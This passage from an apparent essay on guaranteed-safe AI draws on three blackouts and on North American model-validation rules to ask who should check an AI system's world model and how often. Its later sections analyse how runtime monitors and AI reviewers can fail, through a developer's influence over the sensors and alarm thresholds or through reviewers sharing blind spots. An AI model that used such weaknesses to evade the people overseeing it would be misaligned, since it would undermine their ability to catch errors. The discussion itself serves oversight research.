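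Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI could use nondeterminism, which is a better tool than wider parameter ranges. A modeler could let the power on the DC line vary freely within a band, without saying how its controls work. A proof that covered every pattern within the band would also cover a shift between modes that nobody had described. This would have worked in principle, but the proof would also have had to cover a line whose power swings in time with the generators. If damping is 5 percent, a power swing at the generators' natural frequency eventually has about ten times the effect of a steady change of the same size. The proof would therefore probably have permitted only much smaller transfers to California, on every day of the year. Someone would also have needed a reason to treat the DC line as uncertain, when the standard model described it as a device that held its power constant.

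The steam turbines are a more favorable case for the supporters. Many large units do not raise their output at once when the frequency falls, because their boilers can take minutes to respond. A range from full response to none would have covered this, but it would have had to be that wide. The real dip in frequency was about 1.7 times the simulated one, so a 50 percent safety margin would have been too small.

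Much of the missing information was available before the blackout. Kosterev and colleagues based their model of the DC line on a 1993 paper about modeling its controls. Richard Bunch of BPA, who co-wrote that paper, later advised them. Three years after the paper appeared, the region's shared model still had the simple version of the line. The utilities adopted the corrections as an interim measure for their transfer studies and began a large program to check their power plant data.

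### South Australia, September 28, 2016

Twenty years later, a single protection setting caused a structural error that is easier to isolate. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) is the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in eastern and southern Australia. That afternoon, two tornadoes about 170 kilometers apart damaged three transmission lines. The damage and a fault in Adelaide caused six voltage dips in about a minute and a half.

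During such dips, wind turbines switch to a special mode in which they suspend normal control, stay connected and help the voltage recover. Each of the six dips was within the turbines' limits, and the turbines rode through them as their models predicted. But many turbines also had a protection setting that counted how often they entered this mode. If the count within two minutes exceeded a limit, the turbine disconnected, stopped or reduced its output.

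| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Times they entered the mode | What happened | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett and four others | 2 | 3 | Most turbines disconnected | 6 at some farms, 15 to 19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North and Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | Turbines stopped | 20 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Turbines stayed in operation | 10 |

A ninth wind farm, Mt Millar, lost output for a different reason. Its turbines drop to zero power in a voltage dip and recover slowly. In less than seven seconds, the nine farms lost 456 MW of the 876 MW that all the wind farms together had been producing. Imports from neighboring Victoria rose sharply to fill the gap, and within a second a protection scheme disconnected the link. South Australia was then short of about 1,000 MW, more than half its demand. The frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to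 work, and some 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO had not known about the limit on repeated dips. None of the wind-turbine models it had received, including those from the affected wind farms, represented the limit. AEMO could simulate a wind farm's response to a dip, but the models did not track earlier dips, so a simulated turbine responded to the sixth dip as it would to the first. Engineers could have varied the depth and length of each dip, or the voltage at which a turbine disconnects, and still not reproduced a turbine that stays connected through two dips and disconnects on the third.

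The usual tests would also have missed it. AEMO checks new plants partly by simulation and partly by recording how they respond to real faults over the years, since deliberately short-circuiting the network would endanger the grid and the equipment. Some European manufacturers test a single turbine with artificial dips, but as far as AEMO knew, nobody had tested six dips within two minutes this way. For the same reason, the town's engineers could replay one recorded dip through an accurate copy of their battery's software and still miss a limit of this kind.

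Adding more line failures to AEMO's list of events to prepare for would not have helped either. AEMO has since adopted a procedure for treating the loss of several vulnerable lines as a credible event when severe wind is expected. AEMO concluded that the procedure would not have changed the instructions it sent to power plants on the day of the blackout.

After the blackout, AEMO found a cautious model that worked. On October 3, before it had established the cause, it began to treat the loss of ten suspect wind farms as a single event that could happen at any time, and it limited their output so that the grid could survive it. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, AEMO replaced a wrong description of the wind farms with a broad set of possible behaviors. It lifted the limits as owners changed the wind farms' settings and explained the changes. The example shows that a model can be safe without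 explaining a fault, but AEMO had no reason to suspect these wind farms until they had failed together.

On March 3, 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. The Hallett group of wind farms, which had the new settings, stayed connected through all three. Some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected with the old settings.

Other measures made the grid less dependent on accurate models. A ministerial direction, followed by state regulations on October 12, 2016, limited the flow on the link to Victoria so that the frequency would not change by more than 3 Hz per second if the link failed. AEMO also required at least three large conventional generators to run at all times. It planned to propose new license conditions for generators and changes to the national rules, because the existing performance standards did not specifically require anything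 that would have prevented the wind farms' response. It also recommended a procedure for "type" risks, which arise when many wind farms use the same mass-produced turbine with a hidden feature. The ten thousand batteries with the same software setting would pose this kind of risk.

The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had failed to comply with five clauses of the rules before the blackout and during the electricity market suspension that followed, but had not breached its core obligations for keeping the system secure. An operator can therefore meet those obligations and still use models that lack a decisive feature. The gap in the performance standards did not permit wind-farm owners to leave that feature out of their models.

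AEMO's investigation also found an ordinary wiring fault. Voltage-support devices at one wind farm had responded unexpectedly because someone had installed current sensors with reversed polarity. A model based on the design documents would have shown the devices working correctly. This is a small example of Dickson's objection that the machine on site may differ from the one in the proof.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

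The largest recent blackout, in Spain and Portugal, is a harder case because the official investigation does not focus on the model. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Together, that is slightly more than the western grid lost in 1996. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, including regulators and grid operators from countries the blackout did not reach. The panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026.

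Voltage was the main problem, and engineers control voltage largely through reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes reactive power as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors twice in every cycle, without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, as does a lightly loaded transmission line, while equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators need equipment in the right places to absorb it.

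In the half hour before the 2025 Iberian blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillations. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describe what happened next.

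| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants disconnect or cut output for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
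| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete |

Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to trip. Automatic load shedding started as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers pushed the voltage even higher, although Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

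The panel found several weaknesses behind this cascade. Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Several large conventional generators absorbed less than the rules required and faced no penalty. Ten conventional plants were available to control voltage, fewer than usual. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, called the number of large generators able to control voltage a record low for recent years.

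Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power when operators switch them on. At 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was in service. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors a few minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. To reconnect them, operators had to make a decision and switch them manually, which took longer than the cascade. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

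Finally, many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, without a delay to let brief peaks pass. According to Bialek, plants tripped while the voltage on the transmission grid was still below 435 kV, the highest that Spain permits on its 400 kV network. But even a compliant plant could disconnect at or just above this maximum, because the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

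### Whether Spain's models were at fault

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had considered the system secure. Red Eléctrica (2026) says the panel's final report records that all the analyses showed the system met every security criterion in the regulations. The company has an interest in making this point, since a Spanish regulator opened an investigation of it and several power producers in April 2026.

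Even if the studies were correct, they would not have ruled out the blackout. The main criterion in such studies, N-1 security, requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one element, but this cascade involved many plants in several provinces.

Red Eléctrica says in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant complied with its obligations, but the panel found that some did not. The town's engineers made the same kind of assumption when they wrote that the battery does exactly what the AI system orders. This assumption makes the simulated grid behave better than the real one, even though an operator may be entitled to assume that others follow the rules and may have a good claim against those who don't.

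To the extent that the studies assumed the required trip voltages, they contained a parameter error that a range of trip voltages could have covered. If they had allowed plants to disconnect at any voltage above 420 kV, one trip would have raised the voltage enough to cause the next in some simulations. The engineers would then have concluded that Spain could not safely use the upper part of its permitted voltage range. The panel now recommends a limit of 420 kV, the same as in most of Europe.

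Still, an inaccurate model was not the main cause of the blackout. The final report, as quoted in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* by UKERC, a British energy research center, identifies the key phenomenon as "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". The root causes summarized in ENTSO-E's briefing do not include an inaccurate model. Perfect knowledge of every trip setting might have led operators to keep more conventional plants running, but it would not have made the reactors faster or the renewable plants responsive to voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so with enough of it, the wrong settings might have done little harm.

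Red Eléctrica goes too far in the other direction when it says that the panel found no cause attributable to the company. The panel lists the manual reactors among the causes, and the power producers did not control those. The panel also states that its report does not assign liability, so the report does not clear anyone of it.

The panel calls for better models, but mainly to prevent future problems. It wants operators to share dynamic models to improve damping across Europe, and to save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after any major event. It also recommends checking plants' protection settings and studying how small solar installations behave. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these installations, and data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop panels disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose.

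Some of what happened may never be included in any model. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group before the collapse had tripped. It also could not obtain data on certain earlier trips because the owners said they did not record them, according to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain. Such gaps make it harder to estimate the chance that a model is wrong, because engineers can estimate how often plants disconnect early only if someone records the disconnections.

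### Who had the missing information

These blackouts show that an error in a grid model can be structural and can reverse the model's prediction. In 1996, the model showed swings fading when they were actually growing. A single estimate of the model's usual accuracy would have given little warning of either the DC line's controls or the wind farms' limit on dips, because both had almost no effect until conditions became severe. The blackouts do not show how often grid models are seriously wrong, because investigators examine models most closely after a disaster and do not write reports on the days when the simulation was right.

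Most of the facts missing from the grid models concerned equipment that people had designed, and somebody had them in a manual, a settings file or a published paper. In principle, better sharing of information could have corrected much of what was wrong. *The Iberian Blackout (2025)* reproduced the Spanish collapse on a standard test grid, which suggests that ordinary equations can describe such an event once engineers know what to put in them. The investigations therefore give less support to the view that the world is too complex to model.

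Bialek doubts that this will remain true. He writes that engineers understand individual inverters well but not how thousands of them behave together, and he expects problems that nobody has yet identified. One of the two episodes of swings before the Iberian blackout came from the controls of a renewable plant. When behavior arises from an interaction, no owner has a file that describes it, and only measurements or a very detailed simulation can reveal it.

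The table shows what information the models lacked and where that information was. The first column's entry for Spain relies on Red Eléctrica's statement that its calculations assumed compliance. The answers about earlier data are partly inferred. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, report that the Spanish government's inquiry found unstable voltages in the week before the blackout.

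| Blackout | What the model lacked | Who knew | Could earlier data have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 1996 | The DC line's shifts between modes, automatic generation control, slower voltage controls, the true response of steam turbines, and motors among the loads | BPA's specialists knew the DC line's controls, and plant operators knew how their own units ran. Nobody had exact data on the loads | Yes for the steam turbines, after any large loss of generation. The DC line's behavior would have appeared only when the voltage at its northern end was low |
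| South Australia, 2016 | The limit on repeated voltage dips | Turbine manufacturers. AEMO did not | Only a recording of several deep dips within two minutes, and AEMO had received no report of one that revealed the problem. A question to the manufacturers would have been quicker |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plants that tripped early or absorbed too little reactive power, and probably the response of rooftop solar panels | Plant owners had access to their settings, and inverter manufacturers had data on rooftop panels | Probably in part, from earlier trips and the unstable voltages of the previous week, but some owners kept no record of trips |

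## Who should validate the model

Most of the facts missing from the models in these blackouts were known to someone, but not to the engineers who ran the simulations. To address this, North American rules require the owner of each large piece of equipment to supply a model of it, and they have other organizations check the model.

### How the rules divide the work

The order FERC published on February 24, 2026 approved three relevant standards. MOD-026-2 covers models of individual plants and devices, MOD-032-2 covers the data for a model of the whole grid, and MOD-033-3 covers the comparison of that model with measurements. The town's 10 MW battery would be too small for MOD-026-2, which generally applies to inverter-based resources with a combined capacity of about 20 MW or more. Suppose instead that a company connects a 50 MW battery to the same regional network.

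The company that owns the battery has to send a dynamic model of it to its transmission planner, which studies whether the network in that area will stay reliable. NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), an August 2025 draft of MOD-026-2, requires two sets of documents with the model. For verification, the owner shows that the model's adjustable settings match the installed equipment, and explains in writing why it could not check any others. For validation, it compares the model's behavior with measurements from a staged test or a real disturbance. The planner then accepts the model or rejects it with an explanation. After a rejection, the owner must correct the model or justify keeping it. The owner must also send a new model if a change in hardware, software or settings alters the battery's response.

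The transmission planner works with a planning coordinator, which coordinates such studies over a wider area. Together they decide what the models must contain and, under MOD-032-2, what data they need on lines, loads and generators. As Singh shows in *NERC Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs*, these data go into one model of an interconnection, a large region whose generators all run in step. Each planning coordinator then compares the part covering its own area with how the grid behaved, as MOD-033-3 requires. Grid operators must give the coordinator the recordings it requests or state in writing that they have none. NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025), a draft of MOD-033-3, gives them 30 days.

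| Who | How many | Main duty | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator owners | 1,834 | Supply a model of each plant and evidence that it is accurate | MOD-026-2 |
| Transmission owners | 341 | Do the same for direct-current links and large voltage-support devices | MOD-026-2 |
| Transmission planners | 208 | Accept or reject each model | MOD-026-2 |
| Planning coordinators | 62 | Set data requirements with the planners, and compare the assembled model with measurements | MOD-032-2, MOD-033-3 |
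| Reliability coordinators and transmission operators | 12 and 170 | Hand over measurements | MOD-033-3 |

The numbers come from FERC, and the first includes an estimated 491 owners of smaller plants that NERC is adding to its register. Both NERC and FERC can enforce the standards. None of the organizations in the table has to validate the model of a whole interconnection. NERC's *Technical Rationale MOD-033-3* (2025) leaves that to NERC or to organizations NERC designates.

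Owners are therefore the first to validate their own models. The transmission planner reviews their documents, and only the planning coordinator compares the planning model with measurements that the owners did not select. This comparison is more independent, but it reveals less about any one plant because errors in different plants' models can cancel out. The roles can also overlap. In Texas, ERCOT is the planning coordinator, the reliability coordinator and a transmission operator. ERCOT can therefore obtain recordings easily, but it also uses the planning model it checks.

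These rules might have helped in South Australia. NERC's draft requires detailed models of inverter-based plants to include any active protection that can disconnect the plant in response to voltage or a quantity derived from it. A counter of voltage dips arguably qualifies, so AEMO's engineers would have had grounds to demand that the wind-farm models include it. But the owners could have complied only if they knew the counter existed.

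### The dispute over unsupported models

The rules distinguish two kinds of dynamic model. A positive-sequence model treats the grid's three phases as balanced and leaves out anything faster than a single cycle of the current. It works well for slow swings like those of 1996. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model follows the electrical waveforms in steps of microseconds, so it can represent the fast controls inside an inverter. MOD-026-2 requires EMT models of inverter-based resources and some other equipment, but it exempts a plant operating before the standard takes effect if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model.

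In *Comments of Electric Reliability Council of Texas, Inc., ISO New England Inc* (2025), six grid operators (ERCOT, ISO-NE, MISO, NYISO, PJM and SPP) supported the standard but asked FERC to remove this exemption. They argued that it moves the burden of obtaining a model from the owner, who knows the plant and can enter it, to a planner without that access. Without the model, planners may overlook a danger or set unnecessarily strict limits. The operators suggested that an owner could hire consultants to build a substitute from manuals, current settings, field measurements and staged tests.

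They also objected that if a manufacturer's decision to stop supporting a model ends the owner's duty to provide one, the manufacturer has less reason to continue and the owner has less power to insist. The exemption could also last for many years, because it covers plants that are still going through the connection process and will start operating before the standard takes effect.

NERC replied that the exemption was narrow. Without it, owners would have to build their own models through expensive tests, some of which would deliberately stress a plant and could endanger the grid. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with settings from similar plants. NERC expected the number of exempt plants to shrink as new plants with supported models replaced them.

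FERC sided with NERC, giving weight to its expertise, and found that the operators had not shown a reliability risk large enough to justify removing the exemption. It noted that owners must document the lack of support, and that every plant with a supported model must still provide one when a planner needs it. An exempt plant must still meet the requirement for a positive-sequence model.

Neither side's substitute would reliably reveal a hidden limit like the one in South Australia. The wind farms there allowed two, five or ten voltage dips, so a planner who borrowed the setting from a similar farm could easily have chosen the wrong number. A consultant who measured ordinary disturbances would not have seen the limit, and a staged test would have revealed it only if it included several deep dips in quick succession. If the manufacturer no longer helps and nobody has kept the settings file,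 no one else can fully replace that knowledge, and the ruling determines who has to work without it.

Still, there was a cheaper option between a full set of stress tests and an unchecked generic model. NERC recommended in its May 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, that engineers compare a standard model with records of the plant's performance where the manufacturer has closed or withdrawn support. The comparison uses events that happen anyway. FERC mentioned generic models as an alternative but did not require such a comparison for the exemption.

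The companies that must follow these standards also help to write them. An early draft of MOD-026-2 received only 34 percent approval in an industry ballot, according to NERC's *Verifications of Models and Data for Generators* (2025), which shows that regulators who depend on an industry's knowledge may also need its consent. NERC's *MOD-026-2 Implementation Plan* (2025) links the language on missing EMT models to industry comments about older plants and absent manufacturers. The ballot covered the whole standard, so it does not show how many companies opposed the draft because of these concerns.

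### Why those who know may not tell

An owner pays the full cost of an accurate model, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid. An accurate model can even reduce the owner's revenue. When AEMO suspected that ten wind farms had a limit on repeated dips, it restricted their output until the owners changed their settings and explained the changes. An owner who finds such a limit first therefore has a financial reason not to look further.

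After selling an inverter, manufacturers earn little by maintaining a model of it for the next twenty years, and a detailed model may disclose how their controls work. Planners have the strongest interest in an accurate model but the least access to the equipment. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), from one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, describes the task as a team effort that manufacturers and owners cannot complete in isolation.

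Contracts can correct some of this. NERC advises owners to make manufacturers promise to support the model for the life of the plant. That promise is easiest to get before the purchase, when the manufacturer still wants the sale, so the advice does little for plants bought years ago.

### What NERC found in the owners' models

NERC has evidence of how well owners maintain their models. Since 2016 it has analyzed ten large disturbances in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly cut their output by a total of nearly 15,000 MW, and it named poor modeling as a contributing cause. NERC could not reproduce the plants' behavior in its own studies. In June 2024 it issued an alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024), which required owners to report their plants' settings and models. So few replied by September that NERC extended the deadline to November. *NERC Update to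 IBRWG* (Henry and Penney, 2025) reports that the responses covered 1,601 plants with a combined capacity of more than 185,000 MW and equipment from 17 manufacturers.

*Aggregated Report on NERC Level 2 Recommendation to Industry* (2025) found that many owners did not have the information at hand, although NERC had asked only for data it expected them to keep. Several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to complete the form, and some large owners struggled to obtain even basic controller settings. This weakens the assumption, behind both MOD-026-2 and the six operators' argument, that the owner knows the plant best. The owner can enter the site and demand information, but a supplier may hold the knowledge.

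NERC compared the settings that owners of 150 plants reported from the field with those in the owners' model files and in the model of the whole interconnection. The table shows how often the field settings matched the modeled ones.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's model file and interconnection model | Field and interconnection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 84% | 87% |
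| Strength of response when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which the response begins | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High frequency at which the response begins | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which the plant enters its ride-through mode | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which the plant enters its ride-through mode | 52% | 66% | 37% |

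The interconnection model contained the right low-voltage threshold for only about one plant in four. This setting determines when a plant changes its behavior during a voltage dip. The middle column shows that owners were not the only source of error, since the owner's file often differed from the model that planners used. The owner may have updated one and not the other, or someone may have changed a value while assembling the data.

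NERC produced these percentages by comparing documents and did not visit the plants, so its exercise was closer to model verification than to model validation. It did not report how large the differences were, and some may hardly affect a simulation. Some are probably clerical, since for the frequencies at which the response begins, the model settings that owners typed into NERC's form matched their own model files only about half the time. Clerical error is a weaker explanation for the voltage thresholds. The model settings that owners typed in matched their model files in more than 90 percent of cases, but the model files matched the field settings they reported in only 38 and 52 percent. Some of these owners may have misunderstood the question about field settings.

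About two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability, so a planner who assumed that plants stay connected for as long as their hardware allows would often be wrong. FERC expects owners to submit both a standard model and a manufacturer-specific one, but only 7 percent did, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*. Planners therefore seldom had two models of the same plant to compare.

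NERC stated in its May 2025 alert that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations. It asked them to check, among other things, that a firmware update had not reset a plant's controls to factory values. Companies had to reply to the alert, but NERC could not penalize them for ignoring its advice. Binding rules had not prevented the problem either. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-032-1*, the predecessor of MOD-032-2, already required owners to submit modeling data to planners. The findings came before FERC approved the new standards, so they don't show whether those standards work, but they do show that owners can submit models for years without keeping them accurate.

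### Four possible validators for an AI system's world model

On the grid, whoever owns the equipment must supply the model of it. An AI developer usually doesn't own what its world model describes. For example, the company that sells the town its AI system doesn't own the battery, the line or the residents' cars. It may therefore have a financial interest in the result, as an owner would, but lack an owner's access to the equipment.

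That interest can be large. The AI system could charge the battery at 10 MW if the model limited demand to 40 MW, but at only 2 MW if the limit were 48 MW. A company whose product is worth more when the battery is used more has a reason to believe the 40 MW figure. This can matter even if nobody lies, because engineers may examine unwelcome data more critically than welcome data.

| Validator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest evidence from the grid |
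|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows how the AI system uses the model and can correct it at once | Gains from a lenient model and may lack access to the equipment | Owners' model files often differed from the settings they reported |
| Domain experts | Understand the mechanisms and can recognize a false premise | Depend on information from others | AEMO's engineers did not know about the limit on repeated dips |
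| A regulator | Can demand data from every company and impose penalties | Is far from the equipment and depends on the industry's knowledge | NERC found a pattern across the industry, but only after extending its deadline |
| Another AI system | Can read every document and try a vast number of cases | May share blind spots with the AI that wrote the model | No counterpart in these rules |

The grid's arrangement suggests how to divide the work for the town. The battery's owner would supply the battery model, the network company would supply the demand forecast, and the developer would combine them. Someone with no stake in the sale would then compare the combined model's predictions with meter readings. This would work for equipment but would help little with people or markets, because they have no owner who could supply a model and take responsibility for it.

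Another AI system is the least tested option and may become the cheapest. It could read all the battery's manuals and notice that one mentions a voltage at which the battery disconnects. It could also compare settings files for thousands of plants, which is largely what NERC did by hand for 150. But it cannot find an unrecorded setting without measurements that show the setting's effect.

A second opinion is also worth much less if it comes from a similar system. Dalrymple and colleagues make the underlying point about redundant safety components: if each fails with probability 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of the errors in world models. If they miss them independently, the share that gets past both is

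0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

Now suppose that 5 percent of errors are invisible to both because the two systems learned from the same documents. Each then misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining errors, and the share that gets past both is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3 percent

The second reviewer roughly halved the number of missed errors instead of cutting it by nine-tenths, and a hundred more reviewers of the same kind could never bring the share of errors missed below 5 percent. These figures are invented, but copies of the same AI compared Anthropic's formal and printed proofs, and they may have missed the same errors. Human experts can share blind spots too. In 1996, engineers across western North America used the same model of the direct-current line, which was missing controls.

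### What the proponents specify about auditing

Dalrymple and colleagues write that, above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They require a full expert audit at level 3 but don't say who chooses and pays the experts, what data the experts may demand, or whether they must compare the model with measurements or only read it. NERC's findings show why the comparison matters, since an expert who read only the owners' models would have found few signs that the voltage thresholds were wrong.

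In the 2026 ARIA thesis, Ammann wants tools that let a small human team direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents. The tools should draw the team's attention to the decisions that matter and record where each choice came from. Such a record would have helped NERC, which could see that an owner's file differed from the interconnection model but not who had changed the value.

She also considers how one organization could prove a system's safety to another, for example when a regulator has to accept a supplier's safety case. The supplier has to show that the proof applies to the actual system, and may also need to keep its design private. She points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. An inverter manufacturer might use one to show that its control code never disconnects the inverter above a certain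 voltage, without revealing the code. This would remove one of the manufacturer's reasons for withholding information. The buyer would still have to check whether the installed inverter runs that code and whether the hardware responds as the proof assumes.

Ammann says that these techniques need further work before they can serve this purpose. She also leaves open which institutions could keep such systems accountable and allow people to challenge them. Her approach assumes that AI agents can help substantially without people trusting them blindly, and she acknowledges that how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

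### What would count as independent validation

Dalrymple and colleagues would probably accept a developer's world model if qualified experts who had not written it audited all of it. Dickson would want more than an audit of the model, because he expects any such safety guarantee to need continuous inspection of the machine itself. Oreskes and colleagues would treat even an excellent audit as only partial support for the model.

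Supporters of runtime monitoring consider measurements the most independent check on a model. In ModelPlex, however, the formula that triggers the alarm comes from the verified model, so only the readings are independent of it. If the developer also chooses the sensors and sets the error allowance, it has considerable influence over whether the alarm sounds. A monitor would be a better independent check if the network company owned the meter and an outside engineer set the allowance.

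The grid could soon provide evidence on how far owners can be trusted with the first check. Once MOD-026-2 is in force, NERC could repeat its comparison of 150 plants and add recordings of how they behaved in disturbances. If most models matched both the settings and the recordings, enforceable duties on owners would look sufficient for much of the validation. If the match rates stayed near 40 percent, there would be a strong case for giving the task to someone else. If the exempt plants' generic models predicted behavior in disturbances about as well as detailed models of similar plants, FERC's ruling would have done little harm.

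To compare possible validators for AI world models, a separate team could plant errors in a set of models, such as an undocumented setting that disconnects a battery. Researchers could then give the same models to developers, outside experts and AI reviewers. Each group would look for errors first using only documents and then with measurements. The results would show which errors each group missed and how often the groups missed the same ones. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI could use the miss rates to estimate the chance that a validated model is still wrong, which they need to calculate their bounds. That estimate would probably be too low, because the test would include only errors that somebody had already thought of.

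## How often the model should be validated again

A validator can confirm only that a model was accurate on the day of the check. A week later, a technician may install new software in the battery, or a large new customer may connect to the line. Engineers can check the model again on a fixed date, after a known change, or after a disturbance that gives them new measurements. The grid's rules use all three triggers, but the intervals between checks vary widely.

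### From five years to ten

Regular checks in western North America grew out of the 1996 blackout. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the successor to the WSCC, began to require performance tests of power plants, with mandatory updates every five years. The owner usually had to take the plant off-line for a test, which cost revenue, and two testing firms could get materially different results.

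In 1999 BPA began using recordings of real disturbances instead. The recordings came from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage, current and frequency many times a second against a common clock. WECC formally accepted this method in 2006. For the 1,100 MW Columbia nuclear plant, BPA built a model from four disturbances and rechecked it against ten later ones. BPA estimated that avoiding an off-line test saved the owner $100,000 to $700,000 in revenue.

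BPA also found that 60 to 70 percent of the plant owners' models it tested did not accurately predict how the plants had responded to disturbances. A region with a five-year rule could therefore still have many inaccurate models. The figure does not measure how quickly models become inaccurate, since some of these may have been wrong from the start.

The standards for the whole of North America allowed more time. MOD-026-1 covered voltage controls and MOD-027-1 covered frequency and power controls. Both required an owner to submit a verified model within 365 days of commissioning a plant and again within ten years of the last submission, according to slides from Texas RE (2018), which monitors compliance in Texas. MOD-026-2 replaces both standards and keeps the ten-year interval. The table gives the intervals from NERC's August 2025 draft of MOD-026-2 and its draft of MOD-033-3.

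| Standard | What prompts the check | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-026-2 | A new plant starts commercial operation | 365 days |
| MOD-026-2 | The calendar | 10 calendar years from the last submission |
| MOD-026-2 | A change in hardware, software, firmware, control mode or settings alters the plant's response | 180 days |
| MOD-026-2 | The transmission planner finds a deficiency and asks for a review | 180 days |
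| MOD-033-3 | The calendar, for the steady-state model | 24 months |
| MOD-033-3 | A local disturbance, for the dynamic model | 24 months from the last disturbance used, then 24 months to finish the comparison |

MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3 took effect on April 1, 2026, and MOD-032-2 follows on April 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). But most of MOD-026-2 is not yet binding. Planners have until April 1, 2027 to write their model requirements, and owners until April 1, 2029 to meet them. IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates MOD-026-2* gives the same dates for Ontario.

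This transition leaves a gap because the old standards lapsed when the new one took effect. In *MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026), a compliance engineer at Texas RE answers owners' questions about the transition. A plant last tested in September 2016 would have been due again in September 2026, but under MOD-026-2 its owner can wait until April 2029, more than twelve years after the test. An owner who changes a plant's response in November 2026 also has until April 2029 to send a new model, 29 months instead of 180 days. Perez advises owners not to wait, and regional rules such as ERCOT's may require an earlier update.

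### Waiting for a suitable disturbance

Nobody can schedule a disturbance, so under MOD-033-3 the timing of validation depends on when one occurs. The planning coordinator must use a local event that occurs within 24 months of the last one it used, or the next one if none occurs in that time. It then has 24 months from the event to complete the comparison. To explain why it gets this long, NERC's guidance gives the example of an event in month 23. If the comparison were due in month 24, the coordinator would have one month to finish it, and grid operators may take 30 days just to hand over the recordings.

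Suppose a coordinator checks the model against a disturbance from January 2027, and the town's battery gets new software in February. The coordinator could next use a disturbance from January 2029 and finish that comparison in January 2031. The model could be wrong for almost four years without the coordinator breaking this rule. The error could last even longer in an area with few disturbances, because the check is postponed until one occurs, while owners keep changing their equipment.

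Coordinators may check more often than every 24 months. WECC's modeling group studies every major disturbance, as it did after Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation on July 4, 2012. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025), the 24-month period that began under the previous version of the standard continues under the new one.

MOD-026-2 has a similar rule for single plants. If a plant cannot accept a test signal and no large enough shift in frequency occurs, the owner may send a written statement and validate that part of the model within a year of the next such shift. Plants that average 5 percent or less of their capacity over three years are exempt from the ten-year check, but their owners must still report changes. Some of these plants probably run mainly when the grid is short of power, which is when an error in their models would matter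 most.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

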